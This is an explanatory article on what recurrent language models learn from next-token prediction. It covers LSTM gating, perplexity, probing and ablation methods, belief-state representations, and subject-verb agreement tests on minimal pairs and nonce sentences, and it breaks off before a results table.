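# Using next-token prediction to study what recurrent language models learn

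## What a recurrent language model is and what can be measured in it

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one token at a time and, after each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token may be a word, part of a word or a character. After each prediction, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that it would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Training uses only text, without labels for nouns or rules for matching verbs to subjects. Researchers have therefore used these models since about 1990 to study how much of a language's structure can be learned from text alone, and how the network represents that structure.

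### Carrying a state forward

The network turns the token at position t into a list of numbers, the vector xₜ. It then combines xₜ with a second vector, the hidden state, which it computed at the previous position. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the simplest form of the update. With a constant term b added, it reads

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

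W and U are weight matrices, and tanh maps each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are the same at every position and stay fixed after training, while the hidden state changes with every token.

After "the boys", the state h₂ depends directly on "boys" and depends on "the" only through h₁. The model keeps no copy of the text, so anything it retains about "the" must be in h₂. If two different openings produced the same state, the model would make the same predictions after both, as long as the same words followed. In a network with several layers, each layer has its own hidden state, which is the input to the layer above, and "the state" means all of these vectors together.

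Simple networks of this kind are hard to train on long dependencies. For the network to learn that word 1 matters for word 20, the error signal has to travel back through nineteen updates, each of which multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, about 1.4 per cent of the signal is left, and if it is well above 1, the signal grows exponentially.

### The LSTM and its gates

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases this problem with a separate memory vector, the cell state C. Its two central equations are

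Cₜ = fₜ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(Cₜ)

where all products run coordinate by coordinate. C̃ₜ is the candidate, the new content on offer at this step, with values between −1 and 1. The three gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1. The network computes the candidate and each gate from the current input and the previous hidden state, with separate weights for each.

The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell content stays. Its name is misleading, since a value of 1 keeps everything and 0 clears the cell. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell's content shows in the hidden state, which the rest of the network receives.

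*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) sets out a scheme for storing the grammatical number of a subject in a cell until its verb arrives. In an example of this scheme, the network reads "the boys near the car". At "boys" the candidate is 0.8, the input gate is 1 and the forget gate is 0, so the cell now holds 0.8 whatever it held before. Over "near the car" the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so the cell still holds 0.8, even though "car" is singular. The output gate can stay at 0 until the last word before the verb, then open to 1, which makes the hidden state tanh(0.8), or about 0.66. Along the cell's own path, only the forget gate shrinks the error signal, so such a dependency is much easier to learn than in the simple network.

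Real gates mostly take values between 0 and 1, and small differences compound over time. Karpathy and colleagues counted a gate as saturated at the top when it exceeded 0.9, and found several forget gates that stayed above this threshold almost all the time. They interpreted the cells with these gates as nearly perfect accumulators. They may be right, but the threshold is loose for a claim about long memory, because a gate held at 0.9 leaves 35 per cent of a value after ten characters, compared with 90 per cent for a gate held at 0.99.

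Here, a unit is one coordinate of the hidden state or the cell state, together with its gates. The model that Lakretz and colleagues studied has two layers of 650 units, 1,300 in total. Analysts can reach different conclusions depending on which of the two vectors they record. In the example above, the cell state held its value over three words while the hidden state was zero, so someone who plotted only the hidden state would have concluded that the unit was idle.

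### From hidden state to probabilities

An output layer turns the top layer's hidden state into one score per token in the vocabulary, by multiplying it with another weight matrix. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(score of w) / sum of exp(score of v) over every token v

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and after "the boys" the scores were 2 for "greet", 1 for "greets" and 0 for "and". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Here "greet" scores 1 higher than "greets", so it is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable. An analyst can therefore compare two verb forms from their scores alone, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, which has 50,000 entries in the model of Lakretz and colleagues.

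Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, and a character model's loss is called its bits per character. For word models, papers usually report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Lower values are better for both measures. If a character model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three characters that occur, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits per character and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for a model that divides its probability equally among four characters each time.

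The best LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues trained on *War and Peace* reached a loss of 1.082 on unseen text. If that loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual in neural-network software, it equals 1.56 bits per character. Assigning equal probability to each of the 87 distinct characters in the text would give 6.44 bits. A count-based model that used the preceding 20 characters had a loss of 1.195, or 1.72 bits, and its file took up 3 gigabytes, compared with 11 megabytes for their largest network.

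Perplexities can be compared only between models that predict the same kind of token. For example, 1.56 bits per character is a perplexity of about 3 per character, but roughly 660 per five-letter word with its space. An average over all tokens also barely changes when a model learns a single rule of grammar. If one token in a hundred is a verb whose form depends on a distant subject, raising the probability of the right form from 0.5 to 1 lowers the model's average loss by only a hundredth of a bit.

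### Four things to measure

Since the average says so little, researchers look at particular predictions and at the machinery behind them.

The most direct measurement is of the model's output probabilities at a chosen point in a text. Lakretz and colleagues gave their model the beginning of a sentence and checked whether the correct form of the verb had a higher probability than the wrong one. Longer strings can be scored by multiplying the probabilities of their successive tokens, each given the text before it. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, score the ending "-ion" after "edit" as the probability of "i" after "edit", times that of "o" after "editi", times that of "n" after "editio". Such tests establish whether the model's predictions reflect a distinction, such as singular versus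 plural, but not how the network arrives at those predictions. On many test sentences, a rule of thumb such as "match the first noun" can give the same answers as a grasp of sentence structure.

An analyst can use whole state vectors to find out which information is present in the network at a given moment. One way is to check which contexts produce similar vectors. Another is to train a diagnostic classifier, a small separate model that tries to read a property such as the subject's number from the frozen state. But a classifier can succeed on information that the model never uses. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden states encoded prediction-relevant information about the whole path through the string. In later work by the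 same group, which Elman describes, the states also encoded differences between paths that didn't matter for the task.

One can also follow a single unit through a text to see when it is active and what its activity correlates with. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez fed the training text back through a character LSTM with 256 hidden units and recorded the five inputs at which each unit's activation was largest in absolute value. This method is easy to do and often hints at a unit's function, but it shows only correlation. A unit that is active at the end of words may be detecting the end of a word, predicting a space, or doing something else that tends to coincide with both.

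To test whether a unit causally affects the model's predictions, an analyst has to change the unit and run the model again. The most common method is ablation, which fixes the unit's activation at zero. Lakretz and colleagues ablated every unit in their network, one at a time, and re-ran the verb test after each. A large drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the unit contributes to the prediction, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret because other units may carry the same information.

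### From Elman's networks to state-space models

The first two of these measurements date from the start of the field. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) used a network whose "context units" stored a copy of the hidden state and fed it back at the next step. This is equivalent to the simple update given earlier, except that Elman's units ranged from 0 to 1. For one experiment, he generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, ran them together without breaks, and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word. He represented each word by an arbitrary code, so nothing in the input indicated that "cat" and "mouse" were similar.

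Elman compared the network's outputs with the actual frequencies of the possible next words in each context, because nobody could predict the exact word. The error by this measure was 0.053. Measured against the word that actually came next, the error was 0.88, which looked poor because switching all outputs off would have scored 1.0. He then averaged the hidden states for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. They split into nouns and verbs, the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into humans and animals.

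The grouping in this famous result is weaker evidence than the predictions are. In a footnote, Elman reports an objection from Tony Plate. Words of the same class occur after similar words, and the hidden state reflects those preceding words, so the average hidden states for words of the same class could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman notes that grouping individual occurrences instead of averages avoids this problem.

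His next study, in 1991, added relative clauses, which put other nouns and verbs between a subject and its verb. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the main verb has to agree with "boys" across "Mary chases". Elman reports that a network with 70 hidden units predicted such verbs correctly, but only when training began with simple sentences and added complex ones in stages. It had failed in pilot runs that used the full mixture from the start. He then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the state vectors vary most. The second such direction, which combined all 70 units, separated singular from plural main subjects and kept them apart through the relative clause until the main verb. Elman warned that the dimensions of interest might not line up with single units, and this warning applies to every later attempt to describe a network unit by unit.

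LSTMs replaced these simple networks and, according to *xLSTM* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2024), led text generation until 2017. They then lost that lead to the transformer, which accesses earlier tokens directly instead of compressing them into a fixed-size state. Most of the detailed work on what recurrent models learn dates from the last years of the LSTM's lead and just after.

Recurrent models have since returned, among them xLSTM, the RWKV series (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*) and the Mamba family of state-space models, the latest of which is *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026). An LSTM layer keeps a vector and computes its gates partly from its previous hidden state. Most of these newer models keep a far larger state, often a matrix, and update it by a linear rule whose coefficients come from the input alone.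 A matrix-memory xLSTM layer as wide as one of the 650-unit layers above would hold about 423,000 numbers, by the formula in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), so examining them one at a time would be much less practical.

The older measurements still apply to some extent. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) decoded intermediate concepts from the recurrent states of four Mamba models. These concepts were harder to recover from the vectors passing between layers. Editing the states often changed which concept the model named, but it changed the answers that depended on that concept much less reliably.

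## Choosing next-token prediction as the training task

Researchers can train the same LSTM to translate sentences, classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, or label parts of speech. To find out what a network can learn from text alone, they usually train it to predict the next token. Most of their reasons are practical, but one is mathematical and applies to recurrent networks in particular.

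### Practical reasons

Next-token prediction needs no annotation, so if a language model's hidden state separates singular from plural subjects, that distinction came from the text and from the way the network learns. Training a network to reproduce a linguist's singular and plural labels would be less informative, because finding grammatical number in its hidden state would show only that it had learned the labels.

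Many kinds of cue can help a model predict the next token. After "the keys near the door", the model's predictions improve if its state registers that the subject is plural, that "door" often ends a sentence, or that the passage is about a burglary. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token, so grammatical cues get no special weight. Training therefore encourages the network to learn spelling, syntax and topic together, but the analyst doesn't know which cue produced a given prediction.

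A language model also assigns probabilities to possible next words at every position in a text, so an analyst can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after a chosen prefix without any further training. The encoder of a translation system doesn't output such probabilities. To look for grammatical number there, an analyst has to train a diagnostic classifier and then work out how much of the result is due to the classifier rather than the encoder.

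Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, add that the task fits the central role of prediction in cognition, citing Bar and Clark. This makes the models interesting to psychologists, but it's weak evidence that people learn language in the same way. Hahn and Baroni's English training text had 2.3 billion words, far more than any child hears, and children also see and handle the things people talk about. The models are more useful as existence proofs. If a network learns a regularity from text alone, then the text contains enough information to learn it. A failure is less informative, because another architecture or longer training might have succeeded.

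### Why the state must hold more than the next word

Next-token prediction can train a recurrent network to retain information that matters five words later, even though each prediction is scored only on the next word. Earlier words can affect later predictions only through the network's state, so the state must carry forward any information about them that those predictions need.

A network might read either of two constructed prefixes, "the key near the" or "the keys near the". The next noun is about equally predictable after both, so losing the difference between one key and several would do almost no harm to that prediction. The difference matters for the verb, because one sentence continues "door is" and the other "door are". The network keeps no copy of the text, so if its state had lost the number, it would have to give "is" the same probability in both sentences.

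If singular and plural subjects are equally common, a model that has not kept the subject's number can do no better than give each verb form half of the probability. This adds −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit to the loss at each agreeing verb, compared with a model that has kept the number. With one such verb in every 20 words, the average loss rises by 0.05 bits per word, which multiplies the perplexity by 2 to the power 0.05, or about 1.035. For the English word-level LSTM that Hahn and Baroni trained, this would raise the perplexity from 48.99 to about 50.7. The increase is smaller when one number is more common. If four subjects in five are singular, a model can give the singular form four-fifths of the probability, which reduces the added loss to an average of 0.72 bits per verb.

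*Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* (Shalizi and Shalizi) gives the general result behind this example. A summary of the past is next-step sufficient if it contains everything the past reveals about the next symbol. It is recursively calculable if the old summary and the new symbol are enough to compute the new summary. A summary with both properties contains everything the past reveals about the whole future.

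To see why, write sₜ for the summary after t tokens. The probability of any particular next two tokens is

P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂ | past) = P(xₜ₊₁ | sₜ) × P(xₜ₊₂ | sₜ₊₁)

and sₜ₊₁ depends only on sₜ and xₜ₊₁. So sₜ determines both factors. The same step extends the product to a third token, a fourth, and so on.

A recurrent network has the second property by construction, because it computes each state from the previous state and the new token. If its predictions are also optimal at every step, its state must contain all the information in past tokens that is relevant to future ones. Here, the state is everything the network carries forward, which in an LSTM includes the cell states and hidden states of every layer. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same notion, defining the hidden nodes of a recurrent network as those whose values, together with the future input,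 are enough to compute the output.

This argument doesn't apply to transformers, because they can look up earlier tokens when they need them. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the result for a transformer's final-layer output. This vector contains enough information to predict all later tokens if it gives the right next-token probabilities and a learned function can compute the next position's vector from it and the next token. Ordinary training doesn't ensure the second condition, so they add a training objective for it.

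### Belief states

In the example with the keys, the state needs to hold the probability that the subject is singular and the probability that it is plural. These are (1, 0) after "the key", (0, 1) after "the keys" and perhaps (0.5, 0.5) after "the sheep". Because "sheep" can be singular or plural, a good predictor should treat both verb forms as possible after "the sheep near the". The probabilities form a belief state, a technical term that implies nothing about whether a network has opinions.

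More generally, text can be modeled as the output of a source with several hidden conditions, where the reader sees only the tokens. The belief state is the probability of each condition given the tokens so far. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers in reinforcement learning and in computational mechanics, which studies the limits of prediction, developed this idea independently. Its other names include causal states and predictive state representations, although the definitions differ in detail.

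Bayes' rule says how the belief should change with each token. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token x the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

The entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a source in condition i emits x and moves to condition j. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Researchers often use an artificial source called Mess3, which has three conditions and three letters, one belonging to each condition. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) uses a version in which the source stays in its condition with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new condition with probability 0.85, or each of the other two with probability 0.075. Before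 any letter arrives, the belief about the source's condition is one third for each. After "a" it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second "a" raises the first probability to 0.97, while a "b" instead gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order matters, because "b" followed by "a" gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The beliefs after all possible strings form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle.

Nobody can write down the hidden conditions or the matrices for English, so the direct tests of belief states in networks use artificial sources, where the right answer is known exactly.

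### Evidence from trained networks

Riechers and colleagues trained LSTMs, simple recurrent networks, GRUs (gated networks without a separate cell state) and transformers on strings from such sources, using ordinary next-token prediction. For each string, they joined the activations of all layers at the last token into one vector. They then fitted a single linear map, with a constant term, from these vectors to the beliefs given by Bayes' rule.

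For the trained LSTM, the map reproduced the Mess3 fractal. The similarities between pairs of beliefs also matched those between their mapped activations almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. The same procedure gave poor fits on untrained networks, so the result isn't an artefact of having many activations to fit. On a second source, Bloch Walk, the fit error fell along with the prediction loss, dropping by more than 80 per cent within the first 20 to 40 training epochs.

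No source with a finite number of hidden conditions can exactly produce the strings of Bloch Walk or of a third source, Moon. Both sources have compact descriptions in the mathematics of quantum theory or its generalisations, hence the paper's title, but the networks and strings themselves are ordinary. The networks' activations matched these compact descriptions closely, but poorly matched approximate models that condition on only the last three tokens (R² between 0.36 and 0.56).

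Most of these fits, though impressive, can't support the argument about the keys. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that in Mess3 the belief and the next-token probabilities can each be computed from the other by a linear map. Any network that predicts the next letter well must therefore have the belief available in this sense, whether or not it stores anything for later. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, note a one-to-one match between beliefs and next-token probabilities for Bloch Walk too. So for two of the three sources, one would expect a good fit from accurate next-token prediction alone.

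A better test needs past sequences that imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for a later one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are equal. For a predictor that tracks its position in the cycle, the first bit gives no information about the second but is needed to predict the third. Their transformer represented such pasts differently. Distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. They found this only when they concatenated the activations of all layers. The full pattern was missing from the final layer, where only the next prediction matters.

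For recurrent networks, the closest counterparts are the old, small experiments of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues and of Elman, whose network retained the main subject's grammatical number through a relative clause that didn't require it. The three-bit cycle experiment would be worth repeating on an LSTM, with the cell states recorded separately, because this would test the retention claim on a source where the correct beliefs are known.

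The argument also allows a state to contain more than the belief. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports on 60 LSTMs and GRUs trained on the paths of simulated walkers. The networks' hidden states contained the quantities that suffice for predicting the walker, but they also varied in other ways. Next-token loss doesn't directly penalize a network for keeping surplus information, so a pattern found in the state may not matter for prediction.

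### Where the argument stops

The sufficiency result concerns optimal models, and no trained language model is optimal. For documents of n tokens, a lemma in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* gives

n × average loss = H + D

H is the entropy of the documents, the lowest expected loss any model can achieve. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over documents is from the true one. A D of 0.05 bits per word could mean that the state has lost grammatical number altogether, or that the model keeps number and is slightly wrong about everything else. For natural language, nobody knows H exactly, so the loss doesn't tell us exactly how large D is. A low loss is therefore a reason to look for a particular piece of knowledge in a model, but it doesn't show that the model has it.

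The pressure to keep a distinction can also be very weak. Suppose a simple rule, "match the most recent noun", gives the right number for 19 agreeing verbs in 20. A model that follows this rule with 95% confidence loses about 0.29 bits per verb, while a model with no information about number loses 1 bit. If one word in 20 is an agreeing verb, replacing the rule with proper tracking of the subject reduces the loss by only 0.014 bits per word. This small gain helps explain why researchers still disagree about whether prediction alone teaches agreement.

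There is direct evidence that transformers take such shortcuts. In their 2026 work on factored representations, Shai and colleagues ran five small sources in parallel and combined their outputs into single tokens. A full joint description of the five sources varies in 242 dimensions, while a separate belief about each takes only 10 in total. When the sources interacted, keeping separate beliefs lost some predictive information. The transformers still learned the separate beliefs first, and moved towards the fuller description only as training continued to push the loss down. An LSTM might well behave similarly, though this experiment doesn't show it.

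Sometimes training fails to teach a model something even when learning it would reduce the loss considerably. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which several paths lead out from a start node. The model is given a shuffled list of the connections, the start and the goal, and must write out the path from start to goal. During training it is always given the correct path so far. Every node after the start has only one way onward, so the model quickly learns to follow connections without using the goal, and it picks the first step at random. With two paths, this guess adds exactly 1 bit of loss per example, as much as losing the number of a subject adds at one verb. Yet standard transformers never got beyond chance, because what remains to be learned is at least as hard as working out whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of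 1s, which is notoriously difficult for gradient-based training. Hu and colleagues mention earlier work in which Mamba, which carries a recurrent state, also failed on the task. A recurrent model needs the relevant information in its state to predict optimally, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

A final limit is that the vector the output layer reads need not be a belief state, even if every prediction is optimal. Hu and colleagues prove this (Theorem 3) with a language that has only two strings, ACA and BCB, both equally likely. The lowest possible loss is 1 bit on the first letter and zero on the others. A model can produce the same vector after A as after B and still predict the second letter perfectly, because it is always C. If the model then produces different vectors after AC and BC, it can also predict the last letter perfectly. All its predictions are optimal, but its vector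 after the first letter contains no information about how the string will end.

The model in this proof can do so because its encoder sees the whole prefix again at each step. If a recurrent network's entire carried state were the same after A and B, it would also be the same after AC and BC, and its loss on the last letter would be 1 bit. In a simple one-layer network, the output layer reads the same vector that the network carries forward, so an optimal network of this kind needs a belief state in that vector. An LSTM can instead keep the first letter in a cell behind a closed output gate until C has passed. The top hidden state would then be identical after A and B, so a distinction missing there may still be present in the cells or in a lower layer.

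In transformers, too, the result depends on where in the network the activations are measured. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained a one-layer transformer on Mess3. Its final activations matched the belief fractal, while the activations halfway through the layer formed a different fractal.

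### Comparing training objectives

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared next-token prediction with three other training tasks: translation, reconstructing the input sentence, and predicting neighbouring sentences. They trained LSTMs on each task, keeping the architecture and the amount and genre of text constant. They then trained classifiers to predict parts of speech and other syntactic categories from the LSTMs' states. The LSTMs trained on next-token prediction did best on these syntactic tests, even with relatively little training text.

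In the same paper, however, frozen LSTMs with random weights did strikingly well when the classifiers had plenty of labelled examples. The effect disappeared with fewer examples. A state that merely mixes up the recent words apparently contains enough information for a well-trained classifier, so the difference between a trained and an untrained network is more informative than raw accuracy.

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, compared language modelling with translation and with two tasks that use linguistic annotation, dependency parsing and semantic role labelling. From each layer, they tried to predict a word's part of speech and the labels of the phrases one, two and three levels above it in the parse tree. Under all four objectives, the labels of larger phrases were easier to predict from deeper layers. This kind of syntactic structure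 is evidently not unique to next-token prediction. The case for using a language model is that the structure also appears without linguistic annotation. These experiments measure what a classifier can predict from the networks' layers, not whether the networks use that information.

Hahn and Baroni made a narrower comparison with reconstruction, using a character LSTM trained to reproduce single words alongside their character language models. They trained a classifier on only 20 words to tell nouns from verbs with the same ending, such as German "Westen" (west) and "stehen" (to stand). For German, it was right 65 per cent of the time with the reconstruction network's states and 89 per cent with the LSTM language model's. For Italian, the figures were 83 and 95 per cent. But the reconstruction network saw words in isolation, so the gap reflects the value of context at least as much as that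 of the training objective.

More recent work modifies the prediction task. The Belief State Transformer adds a second encoder that reads the end of a text backwards. It learns to predict both the next token after the beginning and the token before the ending. It solved all the path-finding tasks on which ordinary next-token prediction failed. On a collection of children's stories, the first version did worse than a standard transformer at next-token prediction, with a loss of 1.013 against 0.929. Hu and colleagues then gave next-token prediction more weight and made other changes, which brought the loss to 0.926. So changing the objective can change what a model's state contains with little effect on next-token loss, the usual measure of its quality.

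### Setting up the model

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a token. Word models are convenient for testing grammar because they predict "is" or "are" in a single step. But their text is already divided into words, and Hahn and Baroni object that finding the words is one of the main problems a learner faces. They therefore trained character models on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with the spaces removed. They kept the punctuation, arguing that it does a similar job to intonation in speech. They also converted all letters to lower case, which removed the capitals that mark nouns in German.

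| | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, million words | 2,333 | 819 | 463 |
| Characters in the vocabulary | 60 | 73 | 59 |
| Character LSTM without spaces, bits per character | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| Character LSTM with spaces, bits per character | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Simple recurrent network without spaces, bits per character | 2.08 | 1.83 | 1.97 |
| Word LSTM, perplexity per word | 48.99 | 37.96 | 42.02 |

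The English LSTM scores 1.62 bits per character without spaces and 1.32 with them. Hahn and Baroni note that spaces are easy to predict and make the following letters easier to predict too, but most of the gap arises because spaces add a character to each word, so the bits are divided by a larger number of characters. If an English word has about five letters, the model without spaces needs 5 × 1.62 = 8.1 bits per word and the model with spaces needs 6 × 1.32 = 7.9.

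Predicting characters instead of words makes long dependencies harder to learn. A verb ten words after its subject is about sixty characters away, counting spaces, so the hidden state must retain whether the subject is singular or plural through about six times as many updates. Retaining this information also reduces the average loss by less than 0.01 bits per character, compared with 0.05 bits per word.

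The choice of vocabulary matters most for word models. Hahn and Baroni's word models had a vocabulary of 50,000 words per language. Their noun and verb test drew on the full range of Wikipedia words, and 92 per cent of the German items and 69 per cent of the Italian ones were missing from the word model's vocabulary, while the character models could process them all. These gaps matter for studying abstract knowledge because rare and new words help show whether a model has learned a general rule or memorised a list. The fixed vocabulary also makes the perplexities in the table hard to compare with the character losses, since a word model doesn't have to predict the spelling of words outside its vocabulary.

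Training starts from random weights, and a different random seed can lead to a different network. A finding from one network may be true only of that network, so researchers should train several. This matters especially for claims about single units, because renumbering the units along with their weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Unit 300 need not do the same job in two networks, and the second network need not have any single unit that does it. The 60 networks in the grid-walker study had very similar hidden states across sizes, depths and the two architectures, but the similarity measure ignores rotations of the state space. A rotation can spread one unit's role over many, so this result doesn't show that single units match across networks. The error bars on Hahn and Baroni's noun and verb results come from 100 random choices of training words for the classifier, so they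 don't show how much the language models would vary.

Finally, a paper should report the loss and say what kind of token was used and how spaces were treated, so that readers can judge whether a model learned its task well enough for a failed grammar test to be informative. Hahn and Baroni stopped all training after 72 hours, before any model had begun to overfit, and they caution that the models may have been at different stages of convergence. Unfinished training may therefore partly explain the simple recurrent network's loss of 2.08 bits in English and any test results that were worse than the LSTM's.

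## Testing grammar through the model's own predictions

Average loss is a poor measure of how well a language model has learned any single rule of grammar. Researchers therefore choose a place in a sentence where the rule allows only one of two word forms and compare the probabilities the model gives to each.

### Comparing two verb forms

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) is the source of the standard example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The analyst feeds in "The keys to the cabinet" and reads the probabilities of "are" and "is" from the output layer. If "are" has the higher probability, the item counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of correct items, and random guessing would give 50 per cent.

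The two versions of the sentence form a minimal pair because they differ only in the number of the verb. "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this item wrong, but would happen to choose the right verb after "The keys to the cabinets".

Counting correct items ignores how large the difference in probability is. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, measure surprisal instead:

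S(xᵢ) = −log₂ p(xᵢ | hᵢ₋₁)

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the network's state just before it reads the word xᵢ. Surprisal is simply the loss on one word, in bits, so improbable words have high surprisal. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Text so far | P(are) | P(is) | Surprisal of "are" | Surprisal of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.08 | 0.005 | 3.6 bits | 7.6 bits | 4 bits |
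| The keys to the cabinet | 0.06 | 0.03 | 4.1 bits | 5.1 bits | 1 bit |

The model gets both items right, so its accuracy is 100 per cent. But the attractor has reduced the advantage of "are" from 4 bits to 1, so "are" is only twice as probable as "is" rather than 16 times as probable. The rest of the probability goes to other words, such as "and" or "were".

Many benchmarks compare whole sentences. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals, and the words before the verb contribute equally to both versions, so any difference arises at the verb or after it. The later words can change which version is more probable. If "on the table" were much more probable after "is" than after "are", the ungrammatical sentence could be more probable overall even though "are" was the more probable verb.

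The test uses pairs of sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its words and meaning. A grammatical sentence about something unusual can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something common. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, report Leivada and colleagues' objection that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version. A model that passes the paired test has therefore done something easier. This matters when comparing models with people, but less when asking whether a model's predictions reflect a particular rule.

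### The dispute over supervision

Linzen and colleagues used the test to find out whether an LSTM can learn agreement without grammatical labels. They extracted about 1.35 million examples of present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and kept 90 per cent for testing, so that even rare constructions would occur often enough to measure. They trained one LSTM with 50 units to read the words before each verb and output "singular" or "plural", and another of the same size only to predict the next word.

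The LSTM trained on labels was wrong for 0.83 per cent of the verbs and the language model for 6.78 per cent. The language model did worse than even a network that learned from the same labels but saw only the common nouns before each verb, which was wrong for 4.2 per cent. All three error rates were low because most of the sentences were easy, often with the verb right after its subject. The difference between the two LSTMs was much larger in sentences with attractors. With four attractors, the LSTM trained on labels had an error rate of 17.6 per cent, while the language model did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. The attractors must have biased its predictions towards the wrong form, since random guessing would have left it at chance.

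Linzen and colleagues also tested a Google LSTM with two layers of 8,192 units, trained on a billion words, because the 50 units in their small language model might have been too few for predicting a vocabulary of 10,000 words. On the same sentences with a single attractor, the Google model was wrong 28.5 per cent of the time and the small model 32.6 per cent. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough for learning agreement and that this architecture needed explicit supervision.

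Two models were too few to support that conclusion, and two groups later reported success with other LSTMs. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found that LSTMs learn agreement on this test if they have enough capacity. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested a 650-unit LSTM language model on sentences from the same collection, after removing 187 that appeared in its training text. The model did far better than Google's and nearly as well as the network trained on labels.

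Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since Google's model had more than twelve times as many units per layer as the one that beat it. Gulordava and colleagues point to careful tuning but leave open which differences mattered. The training text may have mattered too, because their model was trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences, while Google's was trained on a different corpus. Their results still show that an LSTM can learn agreement without labels.

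### Nonsense sentences in four languages

A model can predict the correct verb form without relying on grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could get the plural right by associating barking with dogs rather than neighbourhoods. To remove such cues from meaning, Gulordava and colleagues tested their models on nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless.

"Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" built its test sentences from treebanks, collections of sentences annotated with their grammatical structure, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. A program searched these for constructions in which two words separated by at least three others consistently agree in number. These included subjects with verbs, adjectives with nouns, and pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction. Each sentence then received nine nonce variants, which kept function words such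 as "the" and "for" but replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find" at the end, although both will be very improbable.

They compared the LSTM with three baselines. The unigram baseline picks the form that is more frequent in the training text. The 5-gram model estimates probabilities from counts of sequences of up to five words. The third baseline is an LSTM that sees only five tokens at a time, so it can generalise across similar words but can't carry information over long distances. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on original sentences, then on nonce sentences.

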